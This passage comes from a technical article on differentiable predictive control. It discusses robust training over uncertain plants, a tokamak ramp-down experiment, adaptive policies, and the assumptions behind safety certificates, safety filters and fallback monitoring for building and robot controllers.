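| For $b=1.1$ only | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Average squared error, $b$ uniform | 1.19 | 0.40 | −0.31 |
| Worst case | 1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |

The robust policy is stable throughout the range, but at either end it leaves more than a third of the error after one step. A policy designed for the correct value would remove all of the error in that step.

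A policy trained to minimise average error can perform badly on rare plants. Suppose 99% of the sampled rooms have $b=0.5$ and 1% have $b=1.1$. Minimising the average squared error after one step gives a gain of 1.95, which makes the rare rooms unstable. A longer horizon would correct this, because the growing swings in those rooms would eventually dominate the average.

The policy's performance depends on the chosen range. The gain of 1.25 makes the room unstable if the true $b$ is above 1.6, but a range that is too wide can produce a policy that corrects errors slowly. If $b$ could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.1, the best worst-case multiplier would be 0.83. If $b$ could also be slightly negative, the best worst-case policy would be to leave the heater alone.

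### Why random noise is not enough

Adding random noise to the inputs is easier than choosing a range of plants, but it doesn't prepare the policy for the same errors. Suppose the model has $b=0.5$ and training adds noise $n$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to each input. The average squared temperature error after one step is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x+0.5(-kx+n))^2\right]=(1-0.5k)^2x^2+0.25\sigma^2.$$

The noise term doesn't depend on $k$, so the best gain is still 2. The policy therefore makes the room with $b=1.1$ unstable however much noise the engineer adds.

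Varying $b$ itself is better, but each rollout should keep one value throughout. With a gain of 1.9, the error is multiplied at each step by 0.05 if $b=0.5$ and by −1.09 if $b=1.1$. If $b$ switched randomly between these values at every step, the frequent multiplications by 0.05 would quickly remove the error, but in a real room where $b$ is always 1.1, the error would grow. Noise can also do harm. In the tokamak study, policies trained with input noise failed far more often than those trained without it.

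### Shutting down a plasma at TCV

*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) applied training over a range of plants to a real tokamak in Switzerland. At the end of each experiment, or shot, operators reduce the plasma's current and energy. This ramp-down can push the plasma past several stability limits and cause a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine.

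The researchers combined simple energy and particle equations with small neural networks and fitted the model to 311 earlier ramp-downs. Only five shots in their data came close to the high-performance conditions they wanted to control. They then optimised the planned current, heating and plasma shape over many simulated ramp-downs, each with its own random starting state and physical parameters. For example, the standard deviation was 7.5% for the time the plasma holds its energy and 50% for the radiated power. To avoid excessive caution, they penalised a plan for breaking a limit only if it did so in more than 5% of the simulations.

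The optimiser was an evolution strategy, which uses no model derivatives, and the resulting plan depended only on time. TCV's existing controllers followed the plan, so the experiment didn't test a trained feedback policy like DPC's.

One early shot ended when the plasma became vertically unstable. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall had increased the growth rate of the instability about tenfold. The researchers added such gap errors to the training range, and the new plan kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilise it. A later shot had similar gap errors, but the growth rate did not rise sharply. When the gap was almost exactly right, however, the old plan was more stable, so robustness again involved a trade-off. The researchers had also retrained the model between the two shots, so the added gap errors may not explain the whole difference.

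On the final day, Wang and colleagues ran two shots at 140 kiloamperes and two at 170 kiloamperes, a level for which they had no ramp-down data. All four brought the current below the goal of 40 kiloamperes, whereas the original plan had led to disruptions at about 80. One of the shots at 170 kiloamperes lost some of its heating and developed an instability that the training range didn't include. It didn't behave as predicted, but it still ended safely. They advise caution because the experiment had only nine shots, two of which were used to fix a software problem.

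### Giving the policy an estimate of the plant

A fixed policy is a compromise across all the plants in its range. If the controller can estimate which plant it is running on, the policy can adjust to it. In the room example, a policy given $b$ can use $k=1/b$ and remove the temperature error in one step for any $b$ in the range. With an estimate $\hat b$, each step multiplies the error by $1-b/\hat b$, so the room stays stable as long as $\hat b$ is more than half the true value.

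Iqbal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Function Encoder-Based Differentiable Predictive Control*, built this idea into DPC. They first train a set of 11 to 32 neural networks, $g_1,\dots,g_B$, on recordings from many related plants. A weighted sum of these networks describes how any one plant changes:

$$\dot x\approx\sum_{j=1}^{B}c_j\,g_j(x,u).$$

The networks stay the same for every plant, and only the coefficients $c_j$ differ. DPC then trains one policy, which takes the coefficients as an extra input, over many starting states, targets and sets of coefficients. On a new plant, the controller estimates the coefficients from 100 measurements by least squares, without retraining the model or the policy.

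The researchers compared the method with MPC that used the exact equations of four simulated plants, including the glycolytic oscillator, a model of sugar breakdown in yeast.

| Plant | DPC error | MPC error | DPC time (s) | MPC time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.53 | 1.21 |
| Two tanks | 0.0085 | 0.0042 | 1.13 | 6.75 |
| Glycolytic oscillator | 0.180 | 0.032 | 5.89 | 136 |
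| Quadrotor | 0.022 | 0.024 | 1.93 | 156 |

DPC matched MPC on two plants, but its error was twice MPC's on the tanks and nearly six times MPC's on the glycolytic oscillator, where the input reached its limits. The paper describes these errors as differences between *predicted* and target states, so they may leave out some of the effect of model error. It also does not show how much the estimate helped, because it gives no results for a DPC policy trained over the same range without the coefficients.

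In one test, though, the policy clearly had to adapt. The test used a Van der Pol oscillator with $\dot x_1=d\,x_2$, where $d$ switched from −1 to 1 during the run. Near the target, a fixed linear policy $u=-k_1x_1-k_2x_2$ can stabilise the oscillator only if $d(1+k_1)$ is positive, and no $k_1$ satisfies this for both values of $d$. The adaptive policy stabilised the oscillator before and after the switch. It also kept 20 simulated quadrotors hovering after their mass and inertia changed abruptly.

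The policy by Ni and colleagues adapts without a separate estimation step. It receives the history of measurements and inputs, so it can learn to adjust its behaviour as that history shows which models are plausible.

Iqbal and colleagues note that their method needs measurements of the full state and training data that cover the possible plants. The recent measurements must also contain enough information to identify the plant. Suppose the room with $b=1.1$ is running under $u=-0.5x$, and the controller estimates a model of the form $\dot x=c_1x+c_2u$, treating each step as one unit of time. The state changes by $-0.55x$ at every step, so any coefficients with $c_1-0.5c_2=-0.55$ fit perfectly. The small penalty that stabilizes the least-squares calculation gives $c_1=-0.44$ and $c_2=0.22$, a fifth of the heater's true effect. A policy that used this estimate would raise its gain from 0.5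 to about 2.5 and make a stable room unstable. Adding a test signal to the inputs would prevent this.

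## What can be guaranteed about the trained policy, and on what assumptions?

Most published proofs about DPC policies apply to a policy controlling the model it was trained on. They extend to the plant only under a further assumption about model error.

| Method | What it proves | About which system | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting successful runs | A minimum success rate | The system that ran the tests, usually the model | Test situations are independent and typical of later use |
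| Lyapunov function | The state settles at the target | The model | The function decreases at every state, not only at tested ones |
| Barrier function | The state stays within its limits | The model | The predicted next state is exact |
| Margins from measured errors | A minimum probability that the next step respects the limits | The plant | Future prediction errors resemble the recorded ones |
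| Safety filter | Every applied input is safe | The filter's model | The engineer knows how wrong that model can be |

### Counting successful runs

An engineer can run the policy from many randomly chosen situations and count the successes. Drgoňa and colleagues count a rollout as a success if it respects every limit and ends in a small region around the target. If a share $\hat\mu$ of $m$ independent rollouts succeed, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true success rate $\mu$:

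$$\mu\ \ge\ \hat\mu-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}\qquad\text{with confidence at least } 1-\delta.$$

For 1,000 successes in 1,000 rollouts and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is 0.048, so the certified success rate is 95.2% with 99% confidence. Drgoňa and colleagues use $2/\delta$ in place of $1/\delta$, which lowers the certified rate to 94.9%. Reducing the allowance from 4.8 percentage points to 1 would take about 23,000 rollouts.

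If no rollout fails, a direct calculation gives a better bound. A policy with a true success rate of 99.54% would succeed in 1,000 rollouts in a row only about 1% of the time, because $0.9954^{1000}\approx0.01$. If all 1,000 rollouts succeed, we can therefore be 99% confident that the true success rate is at least about 99.5%.

Drgoňa and colleagues tested their policies with 7,000 rollouts and an allowance of 0.02. The lower bounds ranged from 0.959 for a policy trained on 1,000 starting states to 0.979 for the best of those trained on more. If every rollout had succeeded, the bound would have been 0.98, so the better policies succeeded in almost every rollout.

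The bound requires test situations that played no part in training. The validation algorithm in the same paper does not meet this requirement, because it tests the policy on the same sample of starting states used to train it. If the policy fails, the algorithm repeats this with a larger sample, so a policy has several chances to pass by luck. A separate test set of fixed size avoids both problems.

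A more serious limitation is that rollouts in the model certify only how the policy behaves in the model. In the earlier room example, where the model underestimated the heater, the policy $u=-2x$ was perfect in the model but unstable on the plant. It would pass all 1,000 tests in the model and receive the 95.2% certificate, yet every run on the plant would fail unless it started exactly at the target.

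Testing on the plant would solve this problem, but 1,000 runs of eight hours each would take eleven months. Runs on consecutive days also share the same weather, so they are not independent.

Even on the right system, a rollout covers only a limited time. To draw conclusions about what happens afterward, Drgoňa and colleagues assume that some controller can hold the state in the region around the target. The argument is complete only if that controller takes over in that region, or if the trained policy can also hold the state there.

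### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ resembles an energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step:

$$V(F(x,\pi(x)))-V(x)<0\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ except the target}.$$

Finding such a function proves that the state settles at the target, so there is no need to simulate every trajectory. The earlier hand calculation for the oscillator used one.

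For the room model $x'=x+0.5u$ with the gentle policy $u=-0.5x$, the distance $|x|$ is a Lyapunov function because it shrinks by a quarter at every step. The policy also tolerates some model error. If each prediction is wrong by at most $e$ degrees, the next deviation on the plant is at most $0.75|x|+e$, which is smaller than $|x|$ when $|x|>4e$. With an error of at most 0.1 degrees, the room therefore settles to within 0.4 degrees of the target. The aggressive policy $u=-2x$ lacks this tolerance when the error is in the heater's effect, so its swings on the plant grow.

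Finding a Lyapunov function for a neural policy by hand is rarely possible. In *Neural Lyapunov Differentiable Predictive Control*, Mukherjee, Drgoňa and colleagues (2022) train a second neural network as the Lyapunov function $V$ alongside the policy. The network's structure makes $V$ zero at the target and positive elsewhere. They also add the penalty $\max(0,\,V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t))$ to the DPC loss, which encourages $V$ to decrease at each step but does not guarantee it. In simulation, the method stabilised an unstable system with two states and a vertical-takeoff aircraft.

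A penalty does not guarantee a decrease everywhere, so Mukherjee and colleagues check for the decrease on sampled rollouts and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which again gives a minimum success rate in the model. They assume known dynamics and leave learned models and plant-model mismatch for later work.

A simpler condition requires the state's distance from the target to shrink by a fixed factor at every step. Drgoňa and colleagues penalized any step on which this distance shrank by less than 20% in their linear quadcopter model. In an earlier preprint, they derived stability conditions of this type for linear systems with neural policies.

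### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function shows that the state reaches the target, but the state might break a limit on the way. Engineers use a *control barrier function* $h$ to rule this out. It is positive inside the permitted region, zero on its edge and negative outside, and the policy has to satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\eta\le1.$$

For a room that must stay above 18 degrees, $h$ can be the temperature minus 18. With $\eta=0.1$, a room at 20 degrees may cool to 19.8 in the next step and to 19.62 in the one after. The distance to the limit can shrink by at most a tenth per step, so it never reaches zero.

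Small model errors can make the real system violate this condition. Suppose the model always predicts a temperature 0.1 degrees too high and the policy only just satisfies the condition in the model. The true distance to the limit then follows $h_{t+1}=0.9h_t-0.1$ and approaches −1, so the room settles at 17 degrees. In general, a constant error $e$ can bring the state to $h=-e/\eta$, which in this case is past the limit by ten times the error.

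The remedy is to add the error $e$ to the requirement, so that the predicted $h$ must be at least $(1-\eta)h(x_t)+e$. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024) does this for a controller designed on a simplified model of a more detailed system. It defines the necessary margin at each state as the smallest that keeps the detailed system safe from then on. Computing that margin requires the detailed dynamics, which an engineer with only a learned model does not have.

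### Covering the safe region with training trajectories

Checking the barrier condition on training trajectories leaves the states between them unchecked. In August 2026, *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* proved that a finite number of trajectories can be enough to guarantee the condition at those states too.

The proof starts with the amount by which a training state $x$ exceeds the barrier requirement, $r(x)=h(x_{t+1})-(1-\eta)h(x_t)$. If $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the state, the requirement also holds throughout a ball of radius $r(x)/L$ around $x$. The set of safe states that the system can reach is closed and bounded, so a finite number of these balls can cover it. If the balls around the training states cover the set at every time step, the policy never breaks a limit from any starting state in it.

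The balls can be small. In the room model with the gentle policy, suppose the target is 20 degrees, the limit is 18 and $\eta=0.1$. At the target, $h$ stays at 2 and the condition requires at least 1.8, so the surplus is 0.2. The paper's formula for $L$ gives $1+0.5\times0.5+0.9=2.15$, so a training state at 20 degrees certifies only temperatures within 0.09 degrees of it, although the condition actually holds from 18 to 21.3 degrees. Covering the range from 18 to 21 degrees takes at least 17 training states. A plant with 12 state variables, at 17 values each, would need about 600 trillion.

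The theorem assumes known dynamics, so it does not cover plant-model mismatch. In the room example, a one-step error of up to $e$ degrees would shrink each ball's radius to $(r-e)/L$, and an error of 0.2 degrees would eliminate the ball at the target. The theorem also requires that a safe course of action exist from every permitted starting state and that the policy strictly satisfy the barrier condition at every training state.

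The paper also concludes that the probability of a violation never rises as the number of training samples increases. Its proof adds new balls to the existing ones, but retraining on a larger sample changes the policy, which can shrink or remove the earlier balls. The argument holds only if those balls remain intact.

To satisfy the condition, the paper first trains the policy with ordinary penalties and then fine-tunes it with a log barrier on the surplus $r$. In simulation, a wheeled robot trained on 1,000 random maps with a tenth of the squares blocked hit nothing on 1,000 new ones. For an unstable linear system, a policy trained on 50 states stabilised 96.4% of 1,000 test cases, and one trained on 100 states stabilised all of them.

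A policy for a linear quadcopter model with 12 states stabilised all 2,000 test cases after training on 16 starting states. Balls around 16 points could hardly cover a 12-dimensional region unless each was nearly as large as the region itself, so the test results give stronger support than the covering argument. By the direct calculation above, 2,000 successes certify a success rate of about 99.8%, but only for the equations used in training.

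### Training the model and policy together in a building

Xu and colleagues (2026) address the errors of a learned model directly. Their plant is an EnergyPlus simulation of a four-storey block in Tarragona, Spain, with one apartment per floor. The policy sets four thermostats every 15 minutes to reduce the electricity bill while keeping all eight zones between 19 and 24 degrees.

The model is a small transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, which predicts temperatures and electricity use from the last ten time steps. It first trains alone on one-step predictions. When its validation error stops improving, the model and policy train together on a loss that combines one-step errors, multi-step errors, violations of limits and the electricity bill.

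Joint training creates a new opportunity for exploitation, because the optimiser can lower the predicted bill by changing the model. The model might even learn to predict negative electricity use. To prevent this, the loss counts negative predictions as zero. Xu and colleagues also stop the control objective from working against one-step accuracy. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the one-step prediction loss with respect to the model's weights, and $g_c$ the gradient of the remaining terms. They replace $g_c$ by

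$$\tilde g_c=g_c-\frac{\min(0,\;g_c^\top g_p)}{\|g_p\|^2}\,g_p.$$

If $g_p=(1,0)$ and $g_c=(-2,1)$, the result is $(0,1)$. This removes only the part of $g_c$ that opposed $g_p$. A weight, initially small, then limits how much $\tilde g_c$ changes the model.

### Margins from conformal prediction

Xu and colleagues use *conformal prediction* to turn the model's past errors into safety margins. They set aside recordings for calibration and run the model forward from many starting points under the recorded inputs. At each predicted step $k$, they note the largest temperature error among the eight zones. They then sort the $m$ errors for that step and use the one with rank

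$$\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the margin $r_k$, with $\alpha=0.01$. With 999 errors, this is the 990th smallest. If a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, it exceeds the margin at most 1% of the time. With fewer than 99 errors, the method cannot give a finite margin at this level.

The calculation works for any model and any distribution of errors, but it requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new errors would not change their joint probability. Errors recorded in autumn, for example, may not be exchangeable with errors in January. The 1% is also an average over all situations, so the large errors could all occur on the coldest mornings.

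A new policy can break exchangeability because it changes the inputs. In the room with tiny recorded inputs, the model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.03 degrees, so a 99% margin would be about 0.08 degrees if the errors were normally distributed. Under the policy $u=-2x$, the error is 1.2 degrees for every degree of deviation, so a margin that is correct for the recordings would be too small to be useful for the controller.

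Recording new errors while the trained policy runs on the plant would address this. But in Xu and colleagues' method, the policy takes the margins as inputs, so new margins would change its behaviour, which would change the errors again. An engineer could avoid this loop by keeping the policy's margin inputs fixed and using the new recordings only to check that the margins are wide enough.

### Tightened limits and the certificate

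*Constraint tightening* means training against stricter limits than the real ones. With a margin of $r_k$, the predicted temperature at step $k$ has to stay between $19+r_k$ and $24-r_k$ degrees. If the prediction stays within these limits and is wrong by no more than $r_k$, the real temperature stays between 19 and 24.

The certificate combines this reasoning with Hoeffding's inequality. On a separate set of situations, Xu and colleagues count how often the first predicted temperatures meet the tightened limits and the first inputs are permitted. They use the count to compute a lower bound on the probability that both conditions hold, then subtract the 1% chance that the prediction error exceeds the margin. If 950 of 1,000 situations passed, the plant would respect its limits at the next step with a probability of at least $0.95-0.048-0.01\approx0.89$, where 0.048 is the correction from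 Hoeffding's inequality. Because the count uses the model's predictions, the certificate applies to the plant only under the exchangeability assumption.

Xu and colleagues stress-tested six controllers over a cold January week, using settings chosen to push temperatures towards the limits. Each controller had a one-hour prediction horizon. Violations are measured in degree-hours, so half an hour at two degrees outside the limits counts as one degree-hour.

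| Controller | Bill (€) | Violations (°C·h) | Largest violation (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online MPC | 222.65 | 15.3 | 1.08 |
| Online MPC, tightened | 229.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage DPC | 196.83 | 55.4 | 1.20 |
| Two-stage DPC, tightened | 246.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint DPC | 199.65 | 277.1 | 1.78 |
| Joint DPC, tightened | 248.66 | 0 | 0 |

In this test, the tightening margins were wide enough to remove every violation for both kinds of DPC and 99.4% of them for MPC. They raised the DPC bills by about 25% and the MPC bill by only 3%. Tightened MPC was therefore cheaper than either tightened DPC policy, but it took an average of 12 seconds per decision, compared with less than half a millisecond for DPC.

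Without constraint tightening, the jointly trained policy had five times as many violations as the two-stage one.

Joint training's advantage appeared in the margins and certificates. Xu and colleagues trained 80 joint versions and 16 two-stage versions with different loss weights. Compared with two-stage training, joint training cut the average first-step margin by 31.0%, from 1.665 degrees to 1.149, which widened the permitted range for the first prediction from about 1.7 degrees to 2.7. The median certified probability rose from 0 to 0.814, and the highest was 0.864.

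A policy with a certificate of 0 can still be safe. The tightened two-stage policy stayed within the limits for all 672 steps of the stress test, yet no two-stage version had a certificate above 0.003. The certificate's test requires all eight predicted temperatures to fall within the tightened range at once, so a policy can fail it while the real temperatures remain acceptable. Joint training therefore raised the guarantee that Xu and colleagues could prove, but the higher guarantee does not show that fewer violations would occur.

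The comparison also does not show that joint training itself reduced the first-step margin. The jointly trained models had an extra one-step prediction loss, which alone might have reduced the margin, while the two-stage model was trained only on multi-step predictions. Training a two-stage model with both losses would test this.

The certificate also covers only the next 15 minutes, so it does not rule out a state that is within the limits now but from which no input can prevent a violation an hour later. A probability of 0.814 still allows violations in 18.6% of the 15-minute steps, or about 18 a day.

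### Why long horizons can leave no permitted states

Prediction errors usually grow along a rollout, so later steps have wider margins. The temperature range is 5 degrees wide before tightening, so a margin above 2.5 degrees at each limit leaves no allowed temperature. In the stress test, the joint model's margins grew from 1.17 degrees at the first step to 2.35 at the fourth, which left a range of only 0.3 degrees.

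| Horizon | Two-stage versions with a permitted range at every step | Joint versions with a permitted range at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps (1 hour) | 16 of 16 | 76 of 80 |
| 6 steps (1.5 hours) | 16 of 16 | 35 of 80 |
| 8 steps (2 hours) | 16 of 16 | 4 of 80 |

Joint training made the first margins smaller but usually made the last ones larger. At the fourth step, only 7 of the 80 jointly trained versions had a smaller margin than the two-stage model. At six steps, raising the weight on the multi-step prediction loss from 0.25 to 4 increased the number of usable versions from 0 of 16 to 14 of 16.

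DPC can still train when the permitted range is empty, because it only penalizes violations. The policy then compromises between two limits because it cannot satisfy both. Using one margin for the whole horizon would keep the range from becoming empty, but it would not account for how the errors grow. Two hours is also short for a building that should preheat well before an expensive period.

### Safety filters

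Some protection can wait until the controller is running. A *safety filter* checks each input before it reaches the plant and changes it as little as possible to make it safe:

$$\min_u\ \|u-\pi(x)\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad h(F(x,u))\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x).$$

The filter checks safety with a model $F$, so errors in $F$ can make it accept unsafe inputs. Suppose a room is at 18.5 degrees and the lower limit is 18. The room loses 0.4 degrees per step without heating, and the model predicts that each kilowatt adds 0.5 degrees. The policy would leave the heating off because electricity is expensive. With $\eta=0.1$, the predicted next temperature has to be at least 18.45, so the filter applies 0.7 kilowatts. But if a kilowatt really adds only 0.2 degrees, the room falls to 18.24. At the next step the filter applies 0.75 kilowatts and the room falls to 17.99, which is below the limit, although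 both inputs were safe according to the model.

Adding an error margin to the condition helps if the margin covers the inputs that the filter applies. This is hard to ensure because filters act close to limits, where recordings are often scarce. A filter that shares the policy's model will also miss the errors that the policy exploits. In the house with the unmodelled ventilation, the shared model would predict that the preheated room stays warm. A separate model for the filter, based on simple physics, might at least make different errors.

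A *predictive* safety filter looks several steps ahead and steers the plant towards a set of states known to be safe. In *Differentiable Predictive Control for Robotics*, Viljoen, Shaw Cortez and colleagues (2024) built one for a simulated quadcopter. They collect the DPC training rollouts that stayed within every limit and reached the target, and also treat all states between those trajectories as safe. When there are obstacles, they first change coordinates, because a point between two safe points may lie inside an obstacle.

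The filter acts only when the quadcopter leaves this set. It uses a linear approximation of the policy and flat approximations of the set's boundary, so it needs far less computation than MPC. The quadcopter met its safety requirements in a scenario that the policy had not been trained on. Viljoen and colleagues acknowledge that their way of filling the gaps is not rigorous, because only infinitely many rollouts could justify it. The rollouts also come from the model, so a trajectory that is safe in the model may not be safe on the plant.

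Filters have drawbacks even when their model is correct. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* points out that correcting one input at a time can make the whole trajectory worse, and that solving an optimisation problem online makes DPC slower.

### Monitoring and fallback

DPC does not need its model while the controller runs, but the model can still be used to monitor it. At each step, the computer predicts the next measurement and compares it with the actual one. If a 99% conformal margin is still valid, about 1% of prediction errors should exceed it, or roughly one a day with 15-minute steps. If the errors were also independent, five or more would exceed it on only about 0.3% of days. Real errors tend to cluster, so the engineer should choose the alarm threshold from recordings of normal operation.

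Monitoring can give enough warning to prevent a violation. In the ventilation example, an hour before the room dropped below 18 degrees, it was already 2.4 degrees colder than predicted. On a faster plant, the first large error may come too late to prevent the violation. A monitor also cannot detect an error until the policy applies the inputs that reveal it.

After an alarm, the computer can switch to a conventional controller, such as a thermostat, that does not use the learned model and so is not affected by its errors. The engineer still has to check that this controller can recover from the states in which the switch may happen. In the ventilated house, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees would do so too late, so the fallback has to start heating at the alarm. The system also needs a rule for returning to the DPC policy, for example after a day without large errors,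 or it may switch back and forth.

Falling back need not cost much performance, as the conventional controller's good results on the simulated neural population suggest.
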